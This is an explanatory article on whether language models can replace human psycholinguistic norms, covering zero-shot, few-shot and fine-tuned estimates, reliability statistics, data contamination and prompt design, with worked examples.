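# Can language models replace human behavioural norms? Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned estimates compared with human data

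## What behavioural norms are and how a language model is asked for them

In the psychology of language, a behavioural norm is the average human response to one item, usually a word, phrase or sentence. The response can be a judgment, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how concrete *banana* is, or a behaviour, such as how long readers look at the word. Psychologists publish norms in large tables, some covering tens of thousands of words, so that other researchers can look up values instead of testing people themselves. Since 2023, researchers have also asked large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate norms. How well this works depends on the norm and on how the researcher asks.

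*Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) describes two uses for tables of norms. An experimenter testing whether people recognise one kind of word faster than another has to match the two sets on whatever else affects speed, such as frequency and concreteness, and norms make this possible. Other researchers study the norms themselves. For example, the evidence that people learn words earlier when the words sound like what they mean rests on large tables of both attributes. A common word can have many of these numbers. Concepticon, an online catalogue of word meanings, links *banana* to 317 variables from 47 datasets.

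### Norms from people's judgments

A rating norm is the average of people's ratings of an item. The best-known concreteness norms are in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman. In early 2013 they recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told raters that a concrete word refers to something people can experience through the senses or action, and is most easily explained by pointing or demonstrating, while an abstract word has to be explained with other words. Raters gave each word a number from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), or an N if they did not know it well enough to rate it.

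Each list held 300 words to rate, plus ten that introduced raters to the full range (*shirt*, *infinity*) and 29 control words to catch raters who ignored the instructions. Raters spent about 14 minutes on a list and earned 75 cents. Most words had at least 25 raters, and the published table gives the mean rating for each of the 39,954 words and two-word expressions that at least 85% of raters knew. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* notes that *banana* has the highest possible mean, 5.0, and *glory* has 1.45.

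A mean rating does not show how much raters agree. They agree about *banana*, but *Beyond concreteness* points to words such as *game*, which some people take as a physical activity and others as something more abstract. A norm in the middle of the scale can therefore mean that raters generally judged the word middling, or that some rated it high and others low. When researchers compare a model with "human ratings", they nearly always mean the average, which does not distinguish between these cases.

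Other rating norms differ mainly in the question.

| Attribute | What the rater judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | How far one can experience the thing through the senses (*banana* high, *glory* low) | 1–5 or 1–7 |
| Valence | How pleasant a feeling the word brings up (*kitten* high, *jail* low) | 1–9 |
| Arousal | How exciting that feeling is (*thrill* high, *statue* low) | 1–9 |
| Familiarity | How familiar the word is from the rater's own experience | 1–7 |
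| Age of acquisition | When the rater first learned the word | 1–7, in two-year bands, with 13 and over at the top |
| Iconicity | How far the word's form resembles its meaning (*crash* high) | 1–7 |

Most of these scales are those used in *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), where about 33 people from the University of Glasgow community rated each of 5,553 English words. The example words for valence and arousal come from *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words* (Siew, Chang and Wong, 2025). For *Iconicity ratings for 14,000+ English words* (Winter and colleagues, 2023), over 1,400 American English speakers rated iconicity on a scale that NoRaRe's *Dataset Winter 2024 Iconicity* gives as 1 to 7. The choice of scale can change what the norm means. *Iconicity in English and Spanish and Its Relation to Lexical Category* used a scale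 from −5 to 5, which let raters mark words that sound like the opposite of their meaning (*microorganism* is a long word for a tiny thing), whereas the bottom of the 1-to-7 scale means only "not iconic at all".

### Norms from people's behaviour

A performance norm averages what people do in a task, not their opinions. The classic example is lexical decision, in which participants see a string of letters, either a real word or a made-up one, and press a key to show whether it is real. The norm is the average time to answer correctly for real words. Scott and colleagues mention two local experiments in which average times were just under 600 milliseconds. The largest English collection, the English Lexicon Project, holds four million word-recognition trials from over 1,200 people, according to *Models of visual word recognition*.

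Reading times come from whole texts. Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, work with two kinds:

- In self-paced reading the screen shows one word at a time and the reader presses a key to move on. The reading time is the gap between key presses.
- In eye-tracking the reader sees ordinary text while a camera follows the eyes. Gaze duration is the total time the eyes rest on a word during the first pass, before they move off it.

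In a reading study, the sentence "Does olive oil work for tanning?" would yield six norms, one per word. The value for *oil* would differ from its value in another sentence, because reading speed depends on the preceding words. In concreteness norms, by contrast, a word such as *banana* has a single value regardless of context.

The same sentence has only one memorability score, because memorability belongs to the sentence as a whole. As the McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others* describes the experiment, researchers took 2,500 six-word sentences from novels, news, film dialogue and other sources and showed each of 500 people about 1,000 of them, repeating some. Participants pressed a button whenever they thought they had seen a sentence before. Clark, Tuckute and colleagues, in *Meaning distinctiveness as a key predictor of sentence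 memorability*, score the result as

memorability = (hits + correct rejections) / all presentations

where a hit is a repeat that the participant noticed and a correct rejection is a first showing that the participant let pass. Forgetting a sentence lowers its score, and so does "remembering" it when it is new. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scores .98, near the top, while "We want to make it better." scores .56. An earlier experiment of the same design covered single words. *Pineapple* and *avalanche* did well there, *light* and *happy* badly.

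### What norms cost

Trott estimates the cost of collecting ten ratings for each of 40,000 words, or 400,000 ratings in total. At five seconds per rating, this takes about 556 hours and costs a little over $4,000 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Online raters are often careless, and if the researcher has to discard a quarter of the answers, the cost rises to about $5,400. Rating more attributes raises it further. The Lancaster sensorimotor norms cover eleven (six senses and five parts of the body), which for the same 40,000 words would take 4.4 million ratings and cost about $44,000 before any are discarded. Ratings also depend on context. *Table* is more concrete in "wooden table" than in "data table", and no budget would cover ratings for every phrase in which a word can appear.

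Real studies have cost less than Trott's estimate. Judging by the lists they handed out, Brysbaert and colleagues paid raters about $3.20 an hour, at about two and a half seconds per word, so their 2.4 million ratings probably cost around $5,300 in pay. On Trott's assumptions, the same ratings would have cost about $24,000. His figure is better read as an estimate of what norms cost at a lawful hourly wage than of what psychologists have spent.

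On Trott's numbers, using a model saves less money than one might expect. He paid about $320 for roughly 32,000 estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4, or a cent each, and a five-second human rating at minimum wage also costs a cent. The model was cheaper because it needed one answer per item, while a human norm needs ten or more. Prices and speed have changed since. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, estimate that covering the 100,000 most interesting words of a language would take a few hours and cost very little. Models are even more attractive for performance norms, because every one of those requires an experiment.

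### How a text predictor produces a number

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Conde and colleagues, *picture* is one token while *picnic* is two, *pic* and *nic*. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its dictionary a probability of coming next. It calculates these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numerical parameters set by training on huge amounts of text. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so their questions don't permanently change it.

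Suppose a researcher asks for the concreteness of *banana* and the model gives the token "5" a probability of .8 and "4" a probability of .15, with the rest spread over other tokens (invented figures). A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the answer is 5. At higher temperatures it draws at random in line with the probabilities, so the answer is sometimes 4. Trott set the temperature to 0, as did Clark and colleagues, which makes the output almost repeatable. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable.

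### Three ways of asking

The simplest method is zero-shot prompting, in which the researcher gives the model instructions and an item but no worked examples. For *banana*, the researcher might ask for a concreteness rating from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete) and request only a number. Trott kept his instructions as close as he could to those given to human raters. Clark and colleagues also used zero-shot prompting to estimate how memorable sentences are. They told the model to act as an expert in psycholinguistics and give a number from 0 to 1 with two decimals, where 1 means that people always remember having seen the sentence and never confuse it with another. Beyond the task and the scale, the model has only its training to draw on, and for a word as well documented as *banana*, the training data may include the published norm itself (contamination).

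Few-shot prompting adds a few items and their human norms to the prompt. Conde and colleagues recommend a concreteness prompt that lists *essentialness*, *although* and *hope* as words that would get a 1, and *bat*, *frangipane* and *blackbird* as words that would get a 5, before giving the word to be rated. For sentences, Clark and colleagues include three examples with their measured scores. The examples show the model what the answer should look like and where the ends of the scale lie. Without them, a model may keep all its estimates within a narrow range, such as 2 to 4. The examples do not change the model's weights, so they have no effect on later prompts that omit them.

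Fine-tuning, unlike few-shot prompting, changes the model's weights. The researcher trains the model further on a sample of items with known human values. Each training pair consists of a prompt, such as the one for *glory*, and the right answer, in this case 1.45, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. After hundreds or thousands of such pairs, the researcher uses the plain zero-shot prompt to ask about *banana*, which must not have been in the sample. Clark and colleagues trained on 625 of the 2,500 sentences, going through them three times, and kept the other 1,875 for testing. A fine-tuned model has therefore seen how human values vary across far more items than the handful in a few-shot prompt.

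Conde and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly adapts the model's output and adds little knowledge. Clark and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model's internal representations already hold the relevant information and that a few hundred examples are enough to extract it. If they are right, a bad zero-shot estimate is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Predictors computed from inside the model

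In all three methods the model writes a number and the researcher takes it as an estimate of the norm. Psychologists were already using language models in another way, which involves no question at all. They feed the model an ordinary sentence and read off the probability of each word. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

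If a model gives *tanning* a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "Does olive oil work for", the word's surprisal is about 10 bits; a continuation with a probability of 1 in 4 has a surprisal of 2 bits. Another by-product is the embedding, the list of numbers with which a model represents a word or sentence. Items with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a sentence's average distance from all the others, for example, can be used to measure how distinctive its meaning is.

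Neither quantity is in milliseconds or proportions of correct answers, so to predict a norm the researcher uses human data to fit a regression, an equation that converts the quantity into the norm. The advantage of surprisal is that it is backed by a theory that unexpected words are harder to process, so the researcher can learn something about reading from a good prediction. A prompted estimate may predict better but explain nothing. Clark and colleagues also point to earlier findings that a model's prompted answers do not always match the probabilities it assigns.

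### Measuring the match

Researchers usually judge estimates by their correlation with the human norms. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ is the human norm for item i, yᵢ is the model's estimate, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and negative when high estimates go with low norms. Trott reports Spearman's version, which applies the same formula to the items' ranks and so asks only whether the model puts them in the right order. Both versions ignore the overall level. A model that placed every word exactly one point too high would still score a perfect 1.

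Other papers report R², the share of the variation in the norms that the estimates account for. When it comes from a straight-line fit with one predictor, R² is the square of Pearson's r, so r = .9 gives R² = .81. The same result looks less impressive as R², especially when the correlation is weaker, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

People can readily say how concrete a banana is, but their guesses about which sentences are memorable correlate at only .24 with measured memorability, according to Clark and colleagues. A model trained on what people write may therefore be much more likely to reproduce people's judgments than their behaviour.

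## Collecting human data to test the model against

A language model will almost always produce a number when asked how concrete *banana* is. It will do the same for a word that was rare in its training data, or for an attribute that nobody has defined, and those numbers will look just as plausible. Researchers can tell good estimates from bad ones only by comparing some of them with human values for the same items. In the July 2026 version of their guide, Conde and colleagues advise against publishing any estimates whose method the researcher has not checked in this way. They consider estimates of little use as a replacement for human data if their correlation with human values is below about .7.

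### Finding or collecting human values

The cheapest source of human norms is data that other psychologists have already published. It helps to have two datasets for the same attribute, because a low correlation between the model's estimates and the norms can result from problems with either. If the two human datasets also correlate poorly with each other, the model's estimates may not be the problem.

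The human raters also need to have answered the same question as the model. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared models with the Glasgow norms and with the Lancaster ratings of the six senses, but left out the Lancaster ratings of body parts because the human raters had seen pictures of the body parts and most of the models could only take text.

The question put to human raters can greatly affect how closely a model appears to match them. In *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) first compared familiarity estimates from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with four human datasets that measured something similar: how often people think about or encounter a concept, how often a word occurs, how usual a photographed object is, and how familiar a word is to Chinese learners of German. The model's estimates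 correlated with these datasets at .41 to .67, but the datasets correlated with one another at only .33 to .76, so they were weak evidence of the model's accuracy. The team then collected new ratings of 2,010 words, giving people nearly the same instructions as the model. The model's estimates correlated with these ratings at .82, even though the team had deliberately included many words whose estimated familiarity did not fit their frequency.

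Where a language has few norms, researchers can translate them from another language. For age of acquisition, the German team took English and Dutch norms and kept only the words that were unchanged after machine translation into German and back. That left 18,447 English and 12,966 Dutch words. Translation is safest for attributes such as concreteness, which varies little between languages. There is less reason to assume that German and English children learn a word at the same age, so translated norms are better as an extra check than as the only one.

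Collecting new ratings takes relatively little work. Conde and colleagues put the rate at about 1,000 ratings per person per hour, so having 12 people rate 1,000 words takes about 12 hours in total, or $87 at the US federal minimum wage. In the German study, 63 to 66 people each rated 720 words for £7, roughly £450 in total.

The 2025 preprint of the guide by Conde and colleagues recommended human data for several thousand words. The published version recommends at least several hundred and ideally 1,000, or fewer if they are carefully chosen to cover the whole scale. The lower figure is reasonable if the data are only for checking the model, since every extra word that people rate is one fewer for the model to estimate, but fine-tuning needs more. The published version also adds an ethical requirement that researchers must tell raters if their answers will be used to train or fine-tune a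 model, and let them decline without affecting their participation in the study.

### How many raters are enough

A rating norm is an average over one group of people, and another group would produce a slightly different one. Reliability measures how closely the averages would repeat with a new group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). The usual statistic for ratings is Cronbach's alpha, which most statistical software can compute.

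If the answers of two typical raters correlate at r₁, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Reliability rises with k because individual raters' quirks partly cancel out. The preprint puts r₁ at .2 or more for typical rating scales. When r₁ is .2, 12 raters give a reliability of .75 and 16 give .80. Conde and colleagues suggest starting with 12 raters and checking whether reliability is above .8.

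If it isn't, a rearranged version of the formula shows how many times as many raters the study needs:

factor = R_target·(1 − R_now) / [R_now·(1 − R_target)]

Suppose that 12 raters give a reliability of .6 and the researcher wants .8. Then

0.8 × (1 − 0.6) / [0.6 × (1 − 0.8)] = 0.32 / 0.12 = 2.67

and 2.67 × 12 = 32 raters, or 20 more than before. The preprint uses the same example but prints a factor of 1.6 and a total of 19.2 raters, which would mean only eight more. This is an arithmetic slip: 1.6 is what one gets by leaving the 0.6 out of the denominator. A researcher who stopped at 20 raters would have a reliability of about .71. The main text of the published version does not include the calculation, because the tutorial it belonged to has moved to an online supplement. Reaching .9 from the same starting point would take 72 raters.

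Before paying for more raters, it is worth checking for careless ones by correlating each person's ratings with the average of the others' ratings. Someone who clicked at random will have a correlation near zero. If nobody's correlation is unusually low, the raters probably just disagree about the attribute, as people often do about arousal.

According to the published version, fewer raters are needed, and most ratings have a reliability above .9 with 10 to 15 raters. By the formula, this requires individual raters to correlate at roughly .4 to .5. That seems realistic for familiarity, where the German study had reliabilities above .96 with 21 or 22 raters per list. An attribute on which raters correlate at only .2 would need 36 raters to reach .9.

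### What counts as a good correlation

Unreliable norms limit how well any model can do. The highest correlation to expect between two measures is

r_max = √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. If the norms have a reliability of .8 and the estimates contain no random error (R₂ = 1), the ceiling is √.8 = .89. Even estimates that equalled the true average of the whole population would not be expected to do better, because they could not match the accidents of who happened to take part. A correlation well above the ceiling is therefore suspicious. The model may have learned the published numbers, accidents included.

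Researchers also compare models with two lower benchmarks, and the same formula gives all three. The figures below are for an invented study in which 16 raters correlate with each other at .2, so their average has a reliability of .8.

| Yardstick | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater agreement: one rater against the average of the other 15 | √(.2 × .79) | .40 |
| A second dataset: norms from 16 new people with the same instructions | √(.8 × .8) | .80 |
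| Reliability ceiling: estimates without any random error | √(.8 × 1) | .89 |

A model that correlated with these norms at .5 would comfortably outperform the average rater but still be a poor substitute for the norms. A single rater is easy to outperform because one person's ratings contain a lot of noise, which is also why nobody publishes norms from a single rater.

Trott mainly used this standard. GPT-4 did at least as well as the average rater on five of the six datasets for which he had the figures. In one of them, people judged how related two uses of an ambiguous word are, such as *lamb* in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at .82, compared with .79 for the average rater. Since raters already agreed closely on this task, .82 is a good result, but the comparison doesn't show how many raters it would take to beat the model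 (the "number needed to beat", covered later).

For iconicity, Trott could also compare two human datasets. The ratings by Winter and colleagues correlated with an older set at .48 when the older raters had heard the words and .55 when they had read them. GPT-4's estimates correlated with the same older ratings at .53 and .58, and with those of Winter and colleagues at .63. The model's estimates therefore correlated better with both human datasets than the datasets did with each other. This is more impressive than beating one rater, but it is still not a hard test, because the two human datasets correlate at only about .5.

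Trott uses "inter-annotator agreement" for the agreement between one rater and the rest, while Conde and colleagues use it for the correlation between two datasets. In the invented study above, the first would be .40 and the second .80, so a claim that a model "reaches human agreement" means little unless the reader knows which one the researcher calculated.

The reliability ceiling is the most demanding benchmark and often the most informative. In the new German ratings it was about .98 (√.96), far above the model's .82, so noise in the human data cannot explain much of the gap. The model was wrong about particular words, such as *Hakenkreuz* ("swastika"), which people rated 6.35 out of 7 for familiarity and the model rated 1.02. Most of the words it underestimated this badly were taboo words.

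### Choosing a score

Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are usually similar, but they can differ greatly on a skewed scale, where most words are rated near one end. Suppose people rate how strongly five words involve smell, from 0 to 5, and *theorem* gets 0.1, *Tuesday* 0.2, *window* 0.3, *spoon* 0.4 and *garlic* 4.5. A model gives the same words 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 4.5 (all figures invented). Pearson's r is .99 because *garlic* is so far from the rest that it largely determines the correlation, but Spearman's is 0 because the model ranks the other four words in reverse order.

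The right correlation depends on the use. The model is excellent for picking out smelly words, where the order of *theorem* and *Tuesday* hardly matters, but useless for studying small differences among ordinary words. The preprint recommends calculating both correlations. A Pearson correlation much higher than the other suggests that the match depends on words at the ends of the scale.

Besides ignoring the overall level, both correlations can miss a scale that is too narrow. Here are two more invented models, this time for concreteness:

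| Word | Human norm | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *truth* | 1.0 | 3.00 | 1.5 |
| *luck* | 2.0 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| *music* | 3.0 | 3.50 | 3.5 |
| *storm* | 4.0 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| *chair* | 5.0 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| Pearson's r | | 1.00 | .95 |
| Average error | | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Model A has a perfect correlation with the norms, but it compresses the whole scale into a range of one point and is off by 1.0 on average. An experimenter who used it to find abstract words, say those rated below 2.5, would find none. Model B has a lower correlation, but its estimates are much closer to the norms.

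Something similar happened with the German familiarity estimates. Estimates from German and English versions of the prompt correlated above .9, but the most common estimate was 7 with the German prompt and 6 with the English one. A table that mixed the two would make some words look less familiar only because of the prompt's language, and mixing estimates with human norms carries the same risk. The average error and a plot of the distributions are therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation. An even shift or squeeze like Model A's is easy to correct by fitting a straight line to some of the human values and using it to convert the estimates.

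### Norms that the model may have seen

Companies that train language models can download free tables of norms, and few say exactly what they train on. If a model's training data included the table a researcher tests it on, the model may do well on the words in that table and worse on words nobody has rated, which are the ones the researcher needs it for.

There is good evidence that models memorise other psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han et al., 2026) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires, including a 44-item personality inventory. For the most popular questionnaires, the models had memorised the items and could adjust their answers to reach a given score. In the 2025 preprint, larger models within a family tended to show more contamination. This does not prove that models have memorised norms, because a questionnaire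 has a few dozen items that thousands of documents repeat, whereas a table of norms has thousands of numbers, most of which probably appear in few places.

Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, tested directly whether models recall published norms. They asked three OpenAI models and one Google model to estimate 11 attributes of 390 words, ten times each. The prompt invited decimals so that a model could reproduce a published mean exactly, but none did. The answers were mostly whole or half numbers, yet about half of the correlations between the newer models' average estimates and the norms were above .9.

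The other main test used naming times, which measure how quickly people start to read a word aloud. Psychologists have published these for decades, so a model that was recalling data should estimate them at least as well as it estimates ratings. But the estimates accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation in human times, while a regression on four known influences, including word length and frequency, accounted for 34%.

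Kello and colleagues also found that the other words in a prompt affected the models' estimates. Estimates of how strongly words involve vision correlated with the norms at .35 on average with the original word lists, and at .61 when each list held words with similar vision ratings, along with some extremely visual ones. They argue that if the models were recalling the norms, the original lists should have worked better. However, they had used the human ratings to group the words, so each new list was a clue to the answers.

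Together, the experiments make it unlikely that the models were recalling exact figures, but they are weaker evidence against a rough memory of published data. A model that had retained only that *banana* scores near the top would answer "5" without decimals, and it might retain that more easily than a time in milliseconds. Kello and colleagues accept that published data may have played some part they did not detect.

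Researchers have several other ways to check, all of them with gaps:

- With a fully open model, such as OLMo 2, they can search the training data. For closed models they can only search the web, which misses a lot. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of exam questions, about 38 percentage points of the memorisation in science and technology subjects showed up in the models' behaviour but not in web searches.
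- They can use norms that came out after the model's training data ends. Trott did this with the iconicity norms. He also found that the presence of words in older iconicity datasets did not explain GPT-4's success. The company's stated end date is hard to verify, though.
- They can give the model part of a record and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A match is good evidence of contamination. The lack of one proves little, because the model may have learned from the record without being able to recite it.

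Reading experiments have a different problem, since the texts that participants read are often available online. If a text was in a model's training data, the model may give its words surprisal values that are too low, even if the reading times were not in the data. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, compared five sets of reading-time texts with two large training datasets and found relatively little overlap. That is reassuring for models trained on those two datasets, but it doesn't show whether closed models were trained on the texts.

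The best safeguard against contamination is to test the model on ratings collected after it was trained, for items that had no earlier ratings. New ratings of *banana* will closely resemble the old ones, so a model that has memorised the old ones will still score well. Translated norms have the same weakness. New items are harder to find in English, where most common words already have norms for the popular attributes, so researchers may need to use rarer words, phrases or sentences. It then makes sense to compare these with published items of similar frequency, since a model may do worse on rare words for reasons unrelated to contamination.

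### Raters who use chatbots

When people are asked for new ratings, some may use a chatbot to produce them, a problem Brysbaert and colleagues did not have in 2013. The test would then compare the model partly with another model's output, or its own, and make it look better than it is.

The preprint warns against sending people a spreadsheet to fill in, and notes that even online forms may be unsafe because some apps now answer multiple-choice questions automatically. The German team made raters click a number for each word and gave them no way to download the whole list. Conde and colleagues suggest checking afterwards that no rater's scores correlate more with a popular chatbot's zero-shot estimates than with the other raters' scores.

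Taken literally, that rule could lead researchers to accuse honest people. In the invented study with 16 raters, an honest rater correlates with the average of the others at .40. If a model's estimates correlated at .95 with the true averages, the same rater would correlate with the model at about .42, because the average of 15 people is noisier than the model. A rater who copied from the chatbot would correlate with the model much more strongly, perhaps at .9. A large gap between the two correlations is therefore a better warning sign than a small one.

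### Keeping items back

Testing a model on the same items used to fine-tune it or choose its prompt overstates its performance. A fine-tuned model has already been shown the answers for those items. Similarly, if a researcher tries 30 prompts on the same 200 words and keeps the best, that prompt will have done well partly by chance, and its correlation with the human data will probably be lower on other words. The preprint calls this "prompt" hacking.

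The remedy is to divide the items before running anything. Random assignment is usually fine. The researcher uses one part to choose the prompt and the model, another for any fine-tuning, and holds out the rest for the final test only. The example words in a few-shot prompt must also come from outside the held-out part.

Machine-learning researchers often train on 80% of their data and test on 20%. For norms, Conde and colleagues suggest a 60/40 split in the preprint, ideally with at least 3,000 words, which gives 1,800 for training and 1,200 for testing. A larger test set gives a more precise correlation. If the model correlates with the norms at .80 on 200 held-out words, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .74 to .85. With 1,200 words it runs from .78 to .82, narrow enough to tell whether fine-tuning has made a modest difference.

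If a researcher changes the prompt after a disappointing final test on held-out items, they have used those items to help choose the new prompt, so the next test needs new items.

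## Writing the prompt and reading the answer

Two people who ask the same model how familiar *zucchini* is may get different numbers, perhaps because one left out the quotation marks around the word or sent it in a list with 77 others. Several of these small choices change the correlation between the model's estimates and human norms by .1 or more.

### Choosing a model

Commercial models run only on their company's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a fully open one also comes with its training data, which helps researchers check for contamination. Other researchers can exactly repeat work done with a downloaded model, even years later. Commercial models have usually matched human data better, but Conde and colleagues recommend an open model whenever its correlation with the norms is good enough.

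Until 2025 they got their best results from GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The newer and more expensive GPT-4.5 did worse. They suggest that this was because OpenAI had focused on programming when it developed GPT-4.5, but they did not test this explanation. Familiarity estimates for 100,000 English words would have cost only $2.19 with GPT-4o mini and $35 with GPT-4o.

It is unclear whether newer models fit human ratings better. In the experiments by Kello and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did clearly worse than GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, which did about equally well. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human ratings of 751 English nouns on 14 scales. Larger models matched people better, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of .76, against a human ceiling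 of about .87. This is decent evidence that size helps on those scales, but it doesn't show that a new model beats an old one of the same size, or that any of them would beat GPT-4o at rating familiarity.

Researchers should query any model through its API (application programming interface) rather than a chat website, because websites often add hidden instructions, keep earlier questions in the conversation and offer no control over temperature.

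### Instructions

The obvious starting point for a prompt is the instructions that human raters received. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* used the human questions and added only a request to answer with a number. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) asked four models about 21 attributes of 695 words that children learn early. They removed phrases such as "click the button" from the instructions and let the models answer N for an unknown word.

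Good instructions define the attribute and both ends of the scale. "Rate the familiarity with zucchini on a scale from 1 to 7" does neither. If the list contains only everyday words, a 1 might mean a word that people have seen but cannot define. If it also contains very rare words, a 1 should mean a word they have never come across. The prompt also doesn't specify whether to rate familiarity for an adult native speaker, a child or a language learner. Conde and colleagues adapted a longer prompt from the Glasgow norms, in which they ask for a native speaker's answer and explain that a familiar word is one people often see or hear and easily recognise.

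Reusing the human raters' instructions can cause errors if the published norms use a different scale. In one study of arousal, raters used 1 for "excited" and 9 for "calm", but the scale is reversed in the published norms. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), which asked ten open-weight models for estimates on 14 norms, kept the raters' wording and then subtracted every answer from 10. A researcher who overlooked the reversal would get a negative correlation, which is easy to notice if there are human values to compare with.

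Conde and colleagues have occasionally got better estimates for non-English words by writing the instructions in English rather than in the language of the words. A model trained on little Dutch, for example, may interpret the Dutch word for "concreteness" less accurately than the English one.

### Examples and personas

The few-shot valence prompt in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words* gives three words that would get a 1, including *wreck*, and three that would get a 9, including *vacation*.

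Examples in the prompt can correct how a model uses the rating scale. Hagihara and Miyazawa found that models often ranked words much as people did but spread their ratings over a narrower or wider range. When they asked GPT-4o mini to rate how easily an adult can physically interact with things, its estimates correlated with the human norms at .83 but were distributed quite differently. Average error is therefore a better measure than correlation for checking whether examples have fixed the problem.

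Examples probably can't do much to correct missing or wrong information a model has about other words. An example that rates *fridge* a 7 does not help a model predict whether people know *imam* better than *psalm*. Conde and colleagues suggest keeping examples only if they raise the correlation noticeably, for instance by .05.

Many prompts also assign a role, or persona. Hagihara and Miyazawa told their models, "You are a native English speaker," but did not report a comparison without that line. The controlled tests come from other tasks, with mixed results:

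- *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked models to judge social behaviour. Personas brought Qwen and OLMo closer to human answers and moved GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away.
- *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) tried nine personas based on the audience of the *New Yorker* cartoon contest, each with five examples, on four models. None of them captured the crowd's sense of humour well enough, and fine-tuning did better.

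*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that personas help most with survey questions on which people disagree, because the model then needs extra information to depart from its default answer. If that also holds for word ratings, a persona would help little with the concreteness of *banana*, on which people largely agree. Including "native speaker" in the prompt makes the task clearer and is unlikely to do harm, but there is little reason to add invented details such as an age, job and home state.

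### Output format

The prompt should ask for a number and nothing else, because models otherwise tend to comment on the word or the task. However, models sometimes skip a word, often a taboo word but occasionally an ordinary one. If the answers are bare numbers and a program matches them to the original list in order, every later word gets its neighbour's estimate.

Asking the model to return the word along with the number helps the researcher spot missing items and cases where the model returned a different word from the one it was sent, an error that Conde and colleagues observed. The researcher can then rerun only the failed items. In Conde and colleagues' experience, asking for extra output sometimes makes the estimate worse, so it is worth testing both formats.

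Another warning sign is an excess of round numbers. When GPT-4o estimated the age at which people learn English words, it tended to give whole numbers even though the instructions allowed decimals. If a model rates 100,000 words in whole numbers from 1 to 7, the words fall into at most seven groups, and the ratings can't distinguish words within a group. Conde and colleagues generally prefer a wider range of whole numbers to decimals, such as asking for a number from 10 to 70 and dividing by 10, but rescaling made the estimates worse in their study of familiarity.

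### One item per call

A model's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation. In a list, *zucchini* might get a higher estimate after *aardvark* than after *bread*. Conde and colleagues therefore send each word in a separate call. To check for order effects, they suggest running the same words in two orders and correlating the results. A correlation below about .96 suggests that the order affects the estimates, or that the estimates cover too narrow a range to be stable.

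In experiments by Kello and colleagues, most of the variation in a word's estimate between runs came from the list it appeared in. They sent words in lists of 78 and shuffled them into new lists for each of ten runs, so an estimate could vary because of the word's neighbours or because of random sampling. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in sampling, reduced the variation by only 18 to 25% for the GPT models and 4% for Gemini.

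Listing many items in one prompt saves money because the instructions are sent once instead of with every item. Hagihara and Miyazawa put all 695 words into a single prompt, ran it ten times in random order and averaged the results, which should cancel out much of the order effect. Someone who pastes a list into a chatbot only once can't average out any order effect this way.

### The probabilities behind the answer

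Suppose a model has to estimate the familiarity of *zucchini* from 1 to 5, and gives the answer 3 a probability of .12, 4 a probability of .45 and 5 a probability of .43. At temperature 0 the answer is 4, although 5 was almost as likely. If the software also returns the log-probabilities, the researcher can convert them to probabilities and use all three:

estimate = Σ k · P(k) = (3 × .12) + (4 × .45) + (5 × .43) = 4.31

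Another word might have the same probabilities in reverse, .43 for 3 and .12 for 5. Its whole-number answer would also be 4, but its weighted average would be 3.69. The weighted average thus separates words with the same whole-number answer, and it needs no extra calls to the model.

It works only if each possible answer is a single token. An answer such as 4.25 might consist of three tokens (4, the decimal point and 25), and its probability would be

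P(4.25) = P(4) × P(point | 4) × P(25 | 4 and point)

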